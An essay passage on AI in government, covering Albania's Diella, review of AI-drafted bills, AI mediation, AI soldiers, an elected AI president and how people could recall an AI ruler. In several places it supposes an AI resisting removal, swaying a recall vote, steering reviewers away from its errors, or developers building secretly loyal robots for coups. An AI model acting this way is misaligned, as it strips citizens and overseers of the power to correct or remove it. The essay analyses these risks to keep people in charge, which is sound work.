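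Diella's appointment was a much smaller step legally. *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister*, a commentary from the law firm Akin, notes that the constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens over 18, and that people regard the appointment as symbolic. President Bajram Begaj's decree naming the new ministers left Diella out. Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government* explains that an earlier decree had made Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning" of an AI ministry called Diella. The Albanian Government's list of ministers uses similar wording. CP24 (2025) reported that when journalists asked whether the arrangement violated the constitution, Begaj stopped short of calling it a ministerial post. Rama therefore answers for Diella, and parliament can hold him to account in the usual ways.

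Diella began in January 2025 as an assistant that helped people find documents on a government website. That October an IT specialist told DW it was still "just a chatbot", and the government had published nothing about its training data, its code or who supervised it. In February 2026 an expert quoted in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) saw no public evidence that Diella made decisions by itself. According to Charter97, experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations credited Diella with making procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. That is hard to reconcile with the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, an undated official report that describes bringing AI into procurement as an aim for the following autumn. The report quotes a minister who took up her post in September 2025, so it must mean autumn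 2026 at the earliest.

Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) reports that the case involves 19 procurement procedures worth about €59 million. The allegations are unproven, and the contract to develop Diella is not among the suspect tenders. But they show why it matters who controls a supposedly incorruptible system. Kayser-Bril, in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, had already warned that officials could favour a bidder by altering such a system's code or training data, and that an unauditable system would hide the tampering.

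Rama has since announced a second system, Gjoni, to work on procurement alongside Diella. In the same speech, reported in Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he said that anyone with concerns would be able to check the process by hand. By offering this sensible safeguard, he concedes that bidders shouldn't have to trust the system without a way to check it.

Even an AI that only scored bids would need instructions on how to weigh price against quality. Suppose one builder scores 80 for price and 95 for quality, and another scores 100 and 60. If price counts for 70% of the total, the second builder wins by 88 to 84.5. If price and quality count equally, the first wins by 87.5 to 80. Ford (2020), in *AI for Governance Belongs in Mechanism, Not Policy*, would let AI help apply such a rule but sees no legitimate role for it in making policy. On that view, Albania's parliament could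 let Diella score every tender in the country, as long as people chose the weights.

### Approving a thousand bills

If an AI also drafted the laws, the simplest way to keep people in charge would be to require an elected legislature to approve them, but members might have too little time to find serious mistakes. Suppose the AI sends the legislature 1,000 bills a year and the full chamber has 100 hours to consider them, which is six minutes for each bill. If 50 of the bills contain a serious mistake, members might catch 10 of these and approve the other 40 only because nobody noticed the problem.

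The legislature could divide up the work. If it had 20 committees and each took 50 bills, a committee that met for 300 hours a year could spend six hours on each bill. It would probably find many more mistakes. The other members would have to trust the committee's recommendation, as they often do now, but they could question and replace its members. The committees would still need help from somebody other than the AI, because the extra time might make little difference if the same system wrote the bill, the summary and the answers to members' questions.

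Legislatures already approve a great deal in bulk. British ministers make more than a thousand pieces of secondary legislation in a typical year, and the House of Commons last rejected one in 1979. Most are routine and harmless, and ministers sometimes withdraw faulty ones before a vote, so it is hard to tell from the lack of rejections whether members scrutinise what they approve.

Evidence about officials who review an AI's work is thin. *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* cites a Polish system that recommends how to allocate resources to get people into work. Clerks are supposed to review its recommendations, but they question fewer than 1%. Whether this is a failure depends on how often the system is wrong. If it makes 2 mistakes in every 1,000 recommendations, questioning fewer than 10 may be enough, but if it makes 100, the clerks must be missing more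 than 90.

A legislature could test how well it reviews bills by having an independent office add deliberately flawed ones, much as airports test their staff by adding images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags. If the office added 20 flawed bills and members caught only four, they would know that their approval was weak evidence that a bill was sound. They could then ask for fewer bills, or spend most of their time on the most important ones. But they would have to choose those bills themselves, because an AI that decided which of its own bills deserved attention could steer them away from its mistakes.

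More time would not remove the power an AI would have if it wrote bills that members could only accept or reject. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed in 1978 how large that kind of power can be. Suppose most members want to spend £100 million on schools and always prefer whichever figure is closer to that, and spending will fall to £40 million if no bill passes. An AI could propose £159 million and they would vote for it, because £159 million is £59 million too much and £40 million is £60 million too little. They would have understood the bill and freely approved it, yet they would be spending much more than they wanted. If they could amend the bill, they would change the figure to £100 million.

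Human approval can therefore keep people in charge of a modest number of important bills, if they can also amend those bills and propose their own. A chamber that can only approve or reject a thousand bills a year has given up more power than is apparent.

### Choosing the goals and leaving the rest

Legislators who can't read everything could stop trying and concentrate on what society should aim for. Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, argues that this could be legitimate, and might even get more people involved in politics. His argument has three premises:

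1. People should judge policies by their society's fundamental values, and the first purpose of politics is to find out what those values are.
2. A society should adopt the policies that are best by that standard.
3. In certain areas of science, engineering and economic policy, AI is better than people at finding those policies and putting them into effect.

He concludes that AI should have the power to make policy in those areas. He assumes the third premise for the sake of argument, and says no AI of his time could do the job.

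To test the argument, Sætra imagines a "magical decision box" of unknown origin. People give it goals and constraints, and it produces policies. In rigorous tests it does much better than human experts and makes no major errors, but nobody can work out how. Sætra would use it, and he points out that politicians already follow advice they don't fully understand. He thinks they could judge the box by whether it brought them closer to their goals.

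He also considers the objection that people won't accept a government they take no part in. Under his system, everyone would be equally free to debate society's values, but no one would take part in the details of policy. He thinks this might make politics more accessible, since it is easier to join an argument about how much inequality is fair than one about tax thresholds. As evidence that people can help design an algorithm, he cites WeBuildAI, a project for a service that transports donated food. The project made the service more efficient and its decisions seem fairer. But choosing who gets a food delivery is far simpler than choosing a country's goals.

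One objection is that machines can't be moral, and so should make no decisions that affect people's wellbeing. He replies that this would also rule out brake assistance in cars. He thinks the real problem is deciding who is responsible when something goes wrong. The makers could be legally liable, or a human council could oversee the system.

Sætra sets conditions that the managed society doesn't meet. People must control society's goals through a democratic process, monitor the AI for bias and other harms, and keep backup arrangements so that they can step in or reduce its role. He notes that the Covid-19 pandemic disrupted many systems that had learned from people's normal behaviour. He is especially wary of the companies that build AI, since most of them want to maximise profits, though a box that nobody had made would have no owner.

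The weakness of his proposal is that goals don't separate neatly from policies. One of his examples is traffic lights that keep cars moving while minimising casualties. Suppose slower lights would save two lives a year but delay each of 100,000 drivers by a minute a day. That comes to about 600,000 hours a year, or 300,000 hours for each life saved. People who asked for both safety and speed haven't said whether the delay is worth it. They could agree on how much delay to accept for each life saved, but like the architect's client, many would need to see the result before they knew what they wanted.

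Sætra accepts part of this, since he says technical questions are also political. His system would work better if people could send a policy back after seeing its effects, and the backup arrangements seem to leave room for that. His later work emphasises the risks more. The University of Oslo summarises him as arguing that if human involvement in politics matters to us, we may need new and stronger defences of it, and should be careful about calling any AI "democratic".

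### The Habermas Machine

If people are to set goals for an AI, they need some way of working out what they agree on. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, built a system to help with this and described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published in *Science* in 2024. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher who thought laws should come from citizens arguing with one another. It works as follows:

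1. A small group, usually of about five people, considers a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person writes down an opinion privately.
2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts many statements that the group might support.
3. Another model predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines these predicted rankings, as if holding an election, and shows the group the winner.
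5. Each person writes a criticism. The system uses the criticisms to draft revised statements and picks a winner in the same way.
6. The group members say which statement they prefer.

More than 5,700 people in Britain took part in the experiments. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and outside judges also rated the AI's statements more highly. After the discussions, agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. The revised statements took account of people who disagreed, while still reflecting the majority view. Tessler and colleagues found similar results in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people who together resembled the British population.

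A preference of 56% is a modest lead, and the human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals, with a bonus for writing statements the group liked. The participants never talked to each other; each one wrote to a machine and read its replies. A shopkeeper considering whether a street should be closed, for example, would not have met the customer in a wheelchair who might have changed the shopkeeper's mind. The machine did not check facts, so a group could agree on something false.

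Still, the system leaves people with a real decision. It predicts their rankings to choose a draft, but they then criticise the draft themselves and can refuse to support the result. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a later essay by Tessler and colleagues, discusses whether such systems could make it easier to combine mass participation, serious discussion and political equality. A town hall meeting can manage a serious discussion among 50 people but not among 50,000. The essay treats AI mediation as promising, with many problems still to solve. The platform Habermolt takes the idea further by having AI representatives deliberate in people's place.

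Mediation also works better for some disagreements than others. Everyone in a valley might support a statement that plans for a new reservoir should be fair to residents, even if a woman whose village it would flood still refuses to leave. Somebody then has to decide whether to build the reservoir, and the statement everyone supported may not address that.

### AI soldiers and the constitution

Scott Alexander argues on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that even a country that wanted to keep human politicians might have to hand one kind of power to an AI. He calls this proposal "Kemalist AI", presumably after Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the Turkish republic, whose army saw itself as the guardian of his principles.

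Alexander argues that leaders who would like to be tyrants usually can't be, because they need workers to run the economy and soldiers to fight for them. If the leaders go too far, workers and soldiers who believe in democracy will rise up against them. If AI replaces both groups, a few leaders could seize power without anyone's cooperation. Whether they can depends on whose orders the AI soldiers obey. If the soldiers obey the president, the president can stage a coup. If the president, the Speaker of the House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree, they can stage one together. Voters could in theory approve every military order with their own digital keys, but Alexander doubts that anyone would set this up. He therefore thinks the soldiers should be loyal to democracy itself and refuse any order to overthrow it. He admits this is a form of handover, but says we have already handed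 our governments to human soldiers in much the same way, though that handover is less final.

This is a strong argument, because the alternatives he rejects look worse. But somebody has to decide what loyalty to democracy requires. Suppose a president narrowly loses an election and claims fraud, and the supreme court backs him by five votes to four. AI soldiers that always followed the court would give five judges control of the army. If the soldiers followed their own reading of the constitution, they would in effect be a higher court. Turkey's officers overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980, each time claiming to protect the republic.

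Human soldiers face the same dilemma, but they don't all resolve it the same way. If a fifth of an army refuses to march on parliament, a coup may collapse. A hundred thousand copies of one AI model would probably all reach the same conclusion, so they would either all refuse to take part in the coup or all carry it out. Using several different models would reduce this risk, though models trained on similar data might still make the same mistakes.

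Alexander also describes these AI soldiers as loyal to both democracy and the best interests of the American people. If voters chose a president who was likely to make them poorer, the soldiers would have to decide which loyalty came first. People would keep governing only if the soldiers protected elections and the voters' power to amend the constitution and disband the AI army.

### Electing an AI

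Alexander thinks that once AI soldiers were honest and public-spirited, it would be tempting to let similar AIs govern. In his second proposal, "President Claude", a constitutional amendment allows an AI to run for president. He imagines a 2028 election between four well-known American politicians and a future model, Claude 10. The AI can't lie, has no wants of its own, asks for advice when it needs it and has thought carefully about when to defer to the public. Its policies are also closer to yours than any other candidate's.

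He thinks people who would still refuse to vote for it should explain why. White Americans who voted for Barack Obama in 2008 evidently cared more about judgement and decency than about having a president who looked like them, so he sees no reason for them to insist on a human one. He also thinks the alternative is getting worse, that fifty more years of decline in American politics would probably end in dictatorship, civil war or some other disaster, and that future elections may be contests between psychopaths armed with AI propaganda.

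Voters have so far shown little interest in candidates who promise to hand decisions to software. Kayser-Bril describes Andrew Gray, who ran for parliament in northern England in 2023, promised to let software guide his decisions, and won 99 of about 36,000 votes. A year later Victor Miller, who wanted an AI to run Cheyenne, Wyoming, won 327 of 11,500 votes. Both were humans offering to follow crude systems, so their results are weak evidence of how Claude 10 would do.

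An elected AI could answer Estlund's question about what makes it boss at least as well as a human president can. Voters would have chosen it, the legislature and courts could block it, and it would have to leave after four years if it lost re-election. A country with an AI president could still be democratic by the definition used here. People who voted for it would be delegating, much as voters do now.

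But it would be less clear whom voters had elected. Suppose Claude 10 wins in November, and its developer releases an update in March that makes it slightly more cautious about public spending. A human president's views can also change, but nobody can change them with a software update. Voters would need a law that fixed the elected version for the whole term or let the legislature approve changes.

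The two proposals are also more dangerous together than apart. An AI army is meant to stop a president from seizing power, but it might be a poor check on an AI president that runs on the same model, because the president and the soldiers would share any hidden flaw in it. A country that elected an AI would have good reason to keep its army under a different AI system or under human control.

Suppose none of this goes wrong, and Claude 10 governs so well for two terms that voters abolish the next election as a waste of money. The next day, it would set the same taxes and open the same clinics as before. But if voters disliked the following year's taxes, they could only complain, as in the managed society. With an election, they could replace the AI, as long as they still knew how to govern without it and it would actually give up power.

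## Whether people could take the power back

The voters who abolished Claude 10's next election did so freely and for an understandable reason. The managed society could have begun similarly, with a fair and well-informed referendum in which 60% of people chose to hand government to an AI permanently. If people have a right to govern themselves, it may seem odd to deny them the right to give up self-government.

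### Voting to end voting

The referendum would be a democratic decision, because the people who had to live with the result would have made it as equals. But the result wouldn't be a democracy, because they would have voted away their final say.

It is harder to decide whether they had the right to do this. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that nobody can validly sell himself into slavery, although he thought people should be free to do almost anything else that harms only themselves. We normally respect someone's choices because we value his freedom, and because choosing something is evidence that he can at least bear it. A man who sells himself gives up all later use of his freedom, so if he comes to hate the arrangement, he can't show this by choosing something else. Mill concluded that freedom can't include being "free not to be free".

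A vote for permanent AI rule shows only what people wanted when they voted. In doing so, they gave up the later votes that would have shown whether they still wanted it.

A defender of the referendum can answer that the comparison is too harsh. A slave loses control of his whole life, while a citizen of the managed society loses a tiny share in government and keeps her job, her marriage and her religion. People also make other choices they can't reverse, such as giving a kidney to a brother, without anyone calling them slaves.

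That is a good answer for the 60% who voted yes, but they also gave up power on behalf of the other 40%. Ordinary laws bind the losers of a vote too, but *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib's defence of markets and democracy for a future with advanced AI, points out that losers accept elections because they expect other chances to win. This referendum would leave them no other chance.

### People who never had a vote

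A vote to hand power to an AI would also bind people who never took part in it. Suppose everyone becomes an adult at 18 and dies at 78, with equal numbers at every age. All adults vote, and 60% of each age group votes yes. After ten years, the people who voted yes make up half of all adults. After thirty years, half of all adults have never voted on it, and after sixty, nobody who voted is still alive.

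Thomas Jefferson thought every law had this problem. He wrote to James Madison in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living, and calculated from mortality tables that most adults alive at any time would be dead within about 19 years. He proposed that constitutions and laws should lapse after that long. Madison replied that people couldn't plan ahead if every law was about to expire, and that later generations also benefit from what earlier ones did.

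Modern constitutions mostly follow Madison, but they let the living amend them. Americans banned alcohol by constitutional amendment in 1919 and repealed the ban in 1933. But Germany's 1949 constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy. A defender of the referendum could ask why the living must obey that rule, which was made by people now dead, if they may overturn dead voters' decision to give up democracy.

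The German rule removes one option, whereas permanent AI rule removes every option except the one that earlier voters chose. Under the German rule, later voters can still choose a new government every few years, and the constitution's last article even allows for the people to replace the whole document by a free decision.

Bentham's Bulldog uses a similar point to argue for handover. He thinks fixing today's values permanently would be like the ancient Egyptians forcing theirs on every later society, so he wants AI rulers that revise their values as they learn. But people who object to living under dead Egyptians' values might also object to living under a ruler the Egyptians had chosen, even one that kept revising its values. He also compares handover to the way each generation hands society to the next without deciding to. But parents mostly lose their power by growing old and dying, whereas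 people who lose power in a handover would go on living under the new ruler's decisions, as would their children.

### Reversible in law and reversible in fact

A transfer of power that is permanent by law may still be reversed. An act of 1800 united Great Britain and Ireland "for ever", but most of Ireland left in 1922. A transfer can also outlast its original time limit. In March 1933 the German parliament gave Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws for four years. When the act was about to expire, the parliament contained only Nazis and their chosen allies, who renewed it.

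A country that hands power to an AI could therefore keep the legal right to take it back and still be unable to use that right. Suppose its constitution requires an elected parliament to take over within a year if a majority votes for recall. That clause could stop working even if its text stayed the same.

People might first lose the knowledge they need to judge the AI. Noema's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* describes how this could happen in a government office. The AI's recommendation becomes the default and then the rule. Eventually the clerk seldom overrides it, partly because the institution discourages her and partly because she has forgotten how. This is only an argument, but there is some evidence from medicine. In a 2025 study of four Polish clinics, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues found that after doctors began using AI in some colonoscopies, they detected precancerous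 growths in about 22% of patients when working without it, down from 28% before AI was introduced. The study compared different patients at different times, so something else may explain part of the drop.

Goldstein and Salib argue that voters only need to notice that things are going badly and vote the government out, even if they can't recognise the best policy. Voters could probably do this if hospital queues doubled. They would find it harder if the AI was slowly running down a region's groundwater. In either case, they would also need someone capable to vote in.

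Institutions would also come to depend on the AI. Courts might take on more cases because it drafts their judgments, and builders might sign contracts that assume a permit will arrive the next day. Ending AI rule would then be expensive. Suppose it would cost each household £1,000 after one year, and £1,000 more for every further year. A household that would pay £10,000 to live under a government it could vote for would support ending AI rule after five years and oppose ending it after fifteen, even though its opinion of AI rule hadn't changed.

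Finally, somebody has to enforce the vote. Scholars disagree about democracy's origins, but *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, a LessWrong post, notes that modern states came to rely on ordinary people's taxes, work and willingness to fight. A government that ignored an election could therefore face strikes, unpaid taxes or a mutiny. If AI does most of the work, produces most of the taxable income and guards the government, people lose much of this power. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* adds that governments may find it easy to ignore mass protests, while individual hackers and saboteurs can still disrupt large systems. That would do little to help voters, since saboteurs can act without majority support.

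Even if the AI were willing to give up power, the people who control it might not let it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns, as Scott Alexander does, that leaders with loyal AI soldiers could stage a coup without human supporters. Developers could also build robots that pass every security test but are secretly loyal to someone else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the possibility of a "self-coup", in which officeholders use military AI to stay in office.

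### Losing control without a handover

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control in much the same way without ever voting for a handover. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because they couldn't function without people.
2. AI becomes a more competitive alternative in almost every role, including work, decision-making, art and companionship.
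3. Competition pushes managers and ministers to replace people, as in Dean Ball's example of the company.
4. Institutions then have less reason to look after people, and people have less power to make them do it.
5. The loss happens gradually and may become impossible to reverse.

No AI has to rebel for this to happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) says the political result would be an effective bureaucracy run by AI, with no democratic participation. That sounds like the managed society, except that nothing guarantees the bureaucracy would treat people kindly.

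Bales separates two losses that this argument combines. *Incapacitation* is losing the ability to build a good daily life, and *disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over how civilisation develops. People in the managed society have suffered only disenfranchisement. Kulveit and colleagues fear that this could lead to incapacitation, because nobody would need to keep people well off. Bales, who was writing about AI systems that seize power, thinks the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and he considers the case for expecting it speculative.

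Much of the political argument depends on a comparison with *rentier states*, which live on income from a resource such as oil instead of taxing their citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state that lives on taxes from AI profits to have little reason to represent its citizens. *Position* (2026) accepts this and urges governments to start taxing AI before they lose the incentive to share the money. It exaggerates in claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Most citizens there are far from destitute but have little say over who rules them, so these countries resemble the managed society more closely than the paper suggests.

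### The case for liberal institutions

Jedlička objects that scenarios of this kind include only the feedback that makes things worse. People who see themselves losing power may organise against it, and their expectations can matter as much as the technology. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Jedlička thinks the mere prospect of very advanced AI could cause a similar upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity". The quarrel of late 2026 may be a small example, since executives publicly rejected handover while most human jobs still existed. Jedlička's objection is a good reason not to treat disempowerment as inevitable, but resistance is likely to work best early, while governments still need the people resisting.

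Goldstein and Salib think elected governments would respond in time. They compare today's pessimists to Karl Marx, who saw that industry was pushing down wages and concentrating power but didn't foresee that democracies would build welfare states. If AI replaced most workers, nearly everyone would want the government to tax it and share the proceeds. People would then have money to spend, so firms would still have a reason to make what people wanted.

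They also reject the comparison with oil states. It draws on the work of the economist Hazem Beblawi, who had in mind states that live on income from abroad and need only a few people to collect it. If citizens owned the AI systems, the government would depend on them for taxes, and they could threaten to stop production. Even if one company owned every system, a majority of voters could tax it heavily or take it over. Norway has great oil wealth, and its government still answers to voters.

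Goldstein and Salib doubt that people's work will become worthless. An AI might be the best gardener in the country, but if it could earn £500 an hour designing drugs, people would still pay a human £30 an hour to cut the hedge. They accept that the argument fails if AI systems and people compete for the same scarce resources, such as the land or energy people need to live.

These replies are persuasive as long as votes decide who governs. But nineteenth-century workers could strike as well as vote, and governments needed them in factories and armies. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, which supports the view that established institutions can survive sudden wealth, but oil never replaced Norway's soldiers and tax inspectors. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that politics might be very different if the government owned a single dominant AI. The managed society is closest to that case.

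Their argument about revolt, which shows where the disagreement lies, comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who explain democracy as a way for the rich to make the poor a credible promise. Suppose a country's income is 100, of which the poor get 30. A revolt would permanently destroy 40, and the poor would get the remaining 60 if they won and nothing if they lost.

| Situation | Chance that a revolt succeeds | Average income from revolting | Income without a revolt |
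|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 75% | 45 | 30 |
| Normal times | 20% | 12 | 30 |
| AI police and soldiers | 5% | 3 | 30 |

In a crisis, the rich would promise the poor 50 to prevent a revolt. The poor wouldn't believe them, because the rich could break the promise once the crisis was over. Giving the poor the vote solves this problem, because they can then set taxes themselves in later years too.

If AI police make revolt hopeless, fear of revolt no longer gives rulers a reason to grant anyone the vote. People who already have the vote are safer, because taking it away requires either broad consent or a coup. Goldstein and Salib rely on that difficulty, but AI may make coups much easier, as Forethought warns. Goldstein and Salib reply that new weapons might also make ordinary citizens more dangerous to their rulers, and that AI agents with goals of their own might demand a share of the wealth.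 But such weapons would give governments a strong reason to watch everybody, and the AI agents' demands would protect the agents, not necessarily the people.

### Whether human government would be less stable

A supporter of handover can use the same changes to argue that a well-tested AI might be a safer ruler than a human. The changes would make it easier for a human president to become a dictator, as Alexander fears. If each new president had a 2% chance of ending democracy, the chance that one of the next 25 would do so would be about 40%. Bentham's Bulldog adds that people probably couldn't keep control for very long without a lot of central coordination, because competition would favour those who let AI decide.

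A kind AI would clearly be better than a human dictator if those were the only choices. But the danger of a coup is mainly a reason to have soldiers, human or artificial, that refuse to take part in one, and those soldiers don't have to make policy, such as setting taxes. Bentham's Bulldog's plan would also need coordination. He suggests an international project or tight restrictions on who may build AI rulers, to stop companies and governments from building ones that serve only themselves. Governments that could agree on that might also be able to agree to keep people in charge.

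He wants the AI to pass six tests before people hand over most decisions, but none of the tests requires a way to take those decisions back. Keeping that power might have few drawbacks, since people would rarely use it if the AI stayed as good as he hopes, and they would badly need it if he is wrong about the AI.

### What real recall would need

The history of the first American national bank shows that delegated power can be taken back. Congress chartered the bank for 20 years in 1791 and narrowly refused to renew the charter in 1811. The bank could lobby against closure but couldn't prevent it, and other banks were already operating with staff who knew the business. Five years later Congress changed its mind and chartered another national bank. To recall an AI, people would similarly need a fixed end to its term, experienced replacements, and assurance that it couldn't prevent its own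 removal. They should also be free to reappoint it.

To take power back, people would need a working parliament and ministries with records, budgets and staff. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that people should keep their own institutions because AIs might hand decisions back. Those institutions would matter even more if people had to demand the decisions back. People could still govern with the help of simpler AI systems from a different developer.

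They would also need people who could run these institutions, and reading about government is poor preparation for governing. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars when satellites seemed to have made this unnecessary, then brought the lessons back in 2015, partly for fear of cyberattacks. A country could keep in practice by having people run four of its twenty policy areas each year without the governing AI, so that each area came up every five years. If the areas were equally important and people did the job 10% worse than the AI, the country would be governed about 2% worse overall. Some instrumentalists would call that a waste, but others might accept so small a loss to keep people able to govern in case they needed to take the power back.

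People should also vote regularly on whether to keep the AI. If it stays until they vote it out, busy or contented voters will leave it in place for decades. A mandate that ends every six years unless voters renew it would make them at least consider the question. Germany's Enabling Act of 1933 shows that an expiry date isn't enough by itself, so the country might also return one region to human government for a year at a time, to check that power does change hands.

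A vote to take the power back would work only if the AI didn't resist the result. People would have to count the ballots themselves and be able to shut the AI down without its help. The police who enforced the result must not take orders from the AI.

Preventing the AI from influencing the vote would be harder, because voters need to hear its side. It could warn, perhaps truthfully, that 10,000 people would die if it were recalled, or reopen popular clinics a week before polling day. AI can already out-argue expert human persuaders, so one safeguard would be to let it publish only one statement, which its opponents could answer, and ban it from discussing the vote in private conversations.

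The country would also have to decide whether AI systems could vote. Bentham's Bulldog suggests giving political rights to digital minds and accepts that they would eventually make nearly all the decisions. In a country of 10 million people and 90 million AI voters, recall could fail even if every human wanted it. Goldstein and Salib worry that whoever bought the most computing power could create the most voters. They suggest excluding systems that only do what their owners want, or capping the AI share of the vote. They would put many such rules in the constitution, where an ordinary majority couldn't change them. With a cap of 20%, recall would still need the support of more than 62.5% of human voters if every AI opposed it. Whether even a capped vote would be fair to people, or to the AIs, depends partly on whether AIs have interests that matter morally.

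People would have to agree on all these arrangements before a handover, while governments and companies still needed their cooperation, because afterwards they could only ask the AI to grant them.
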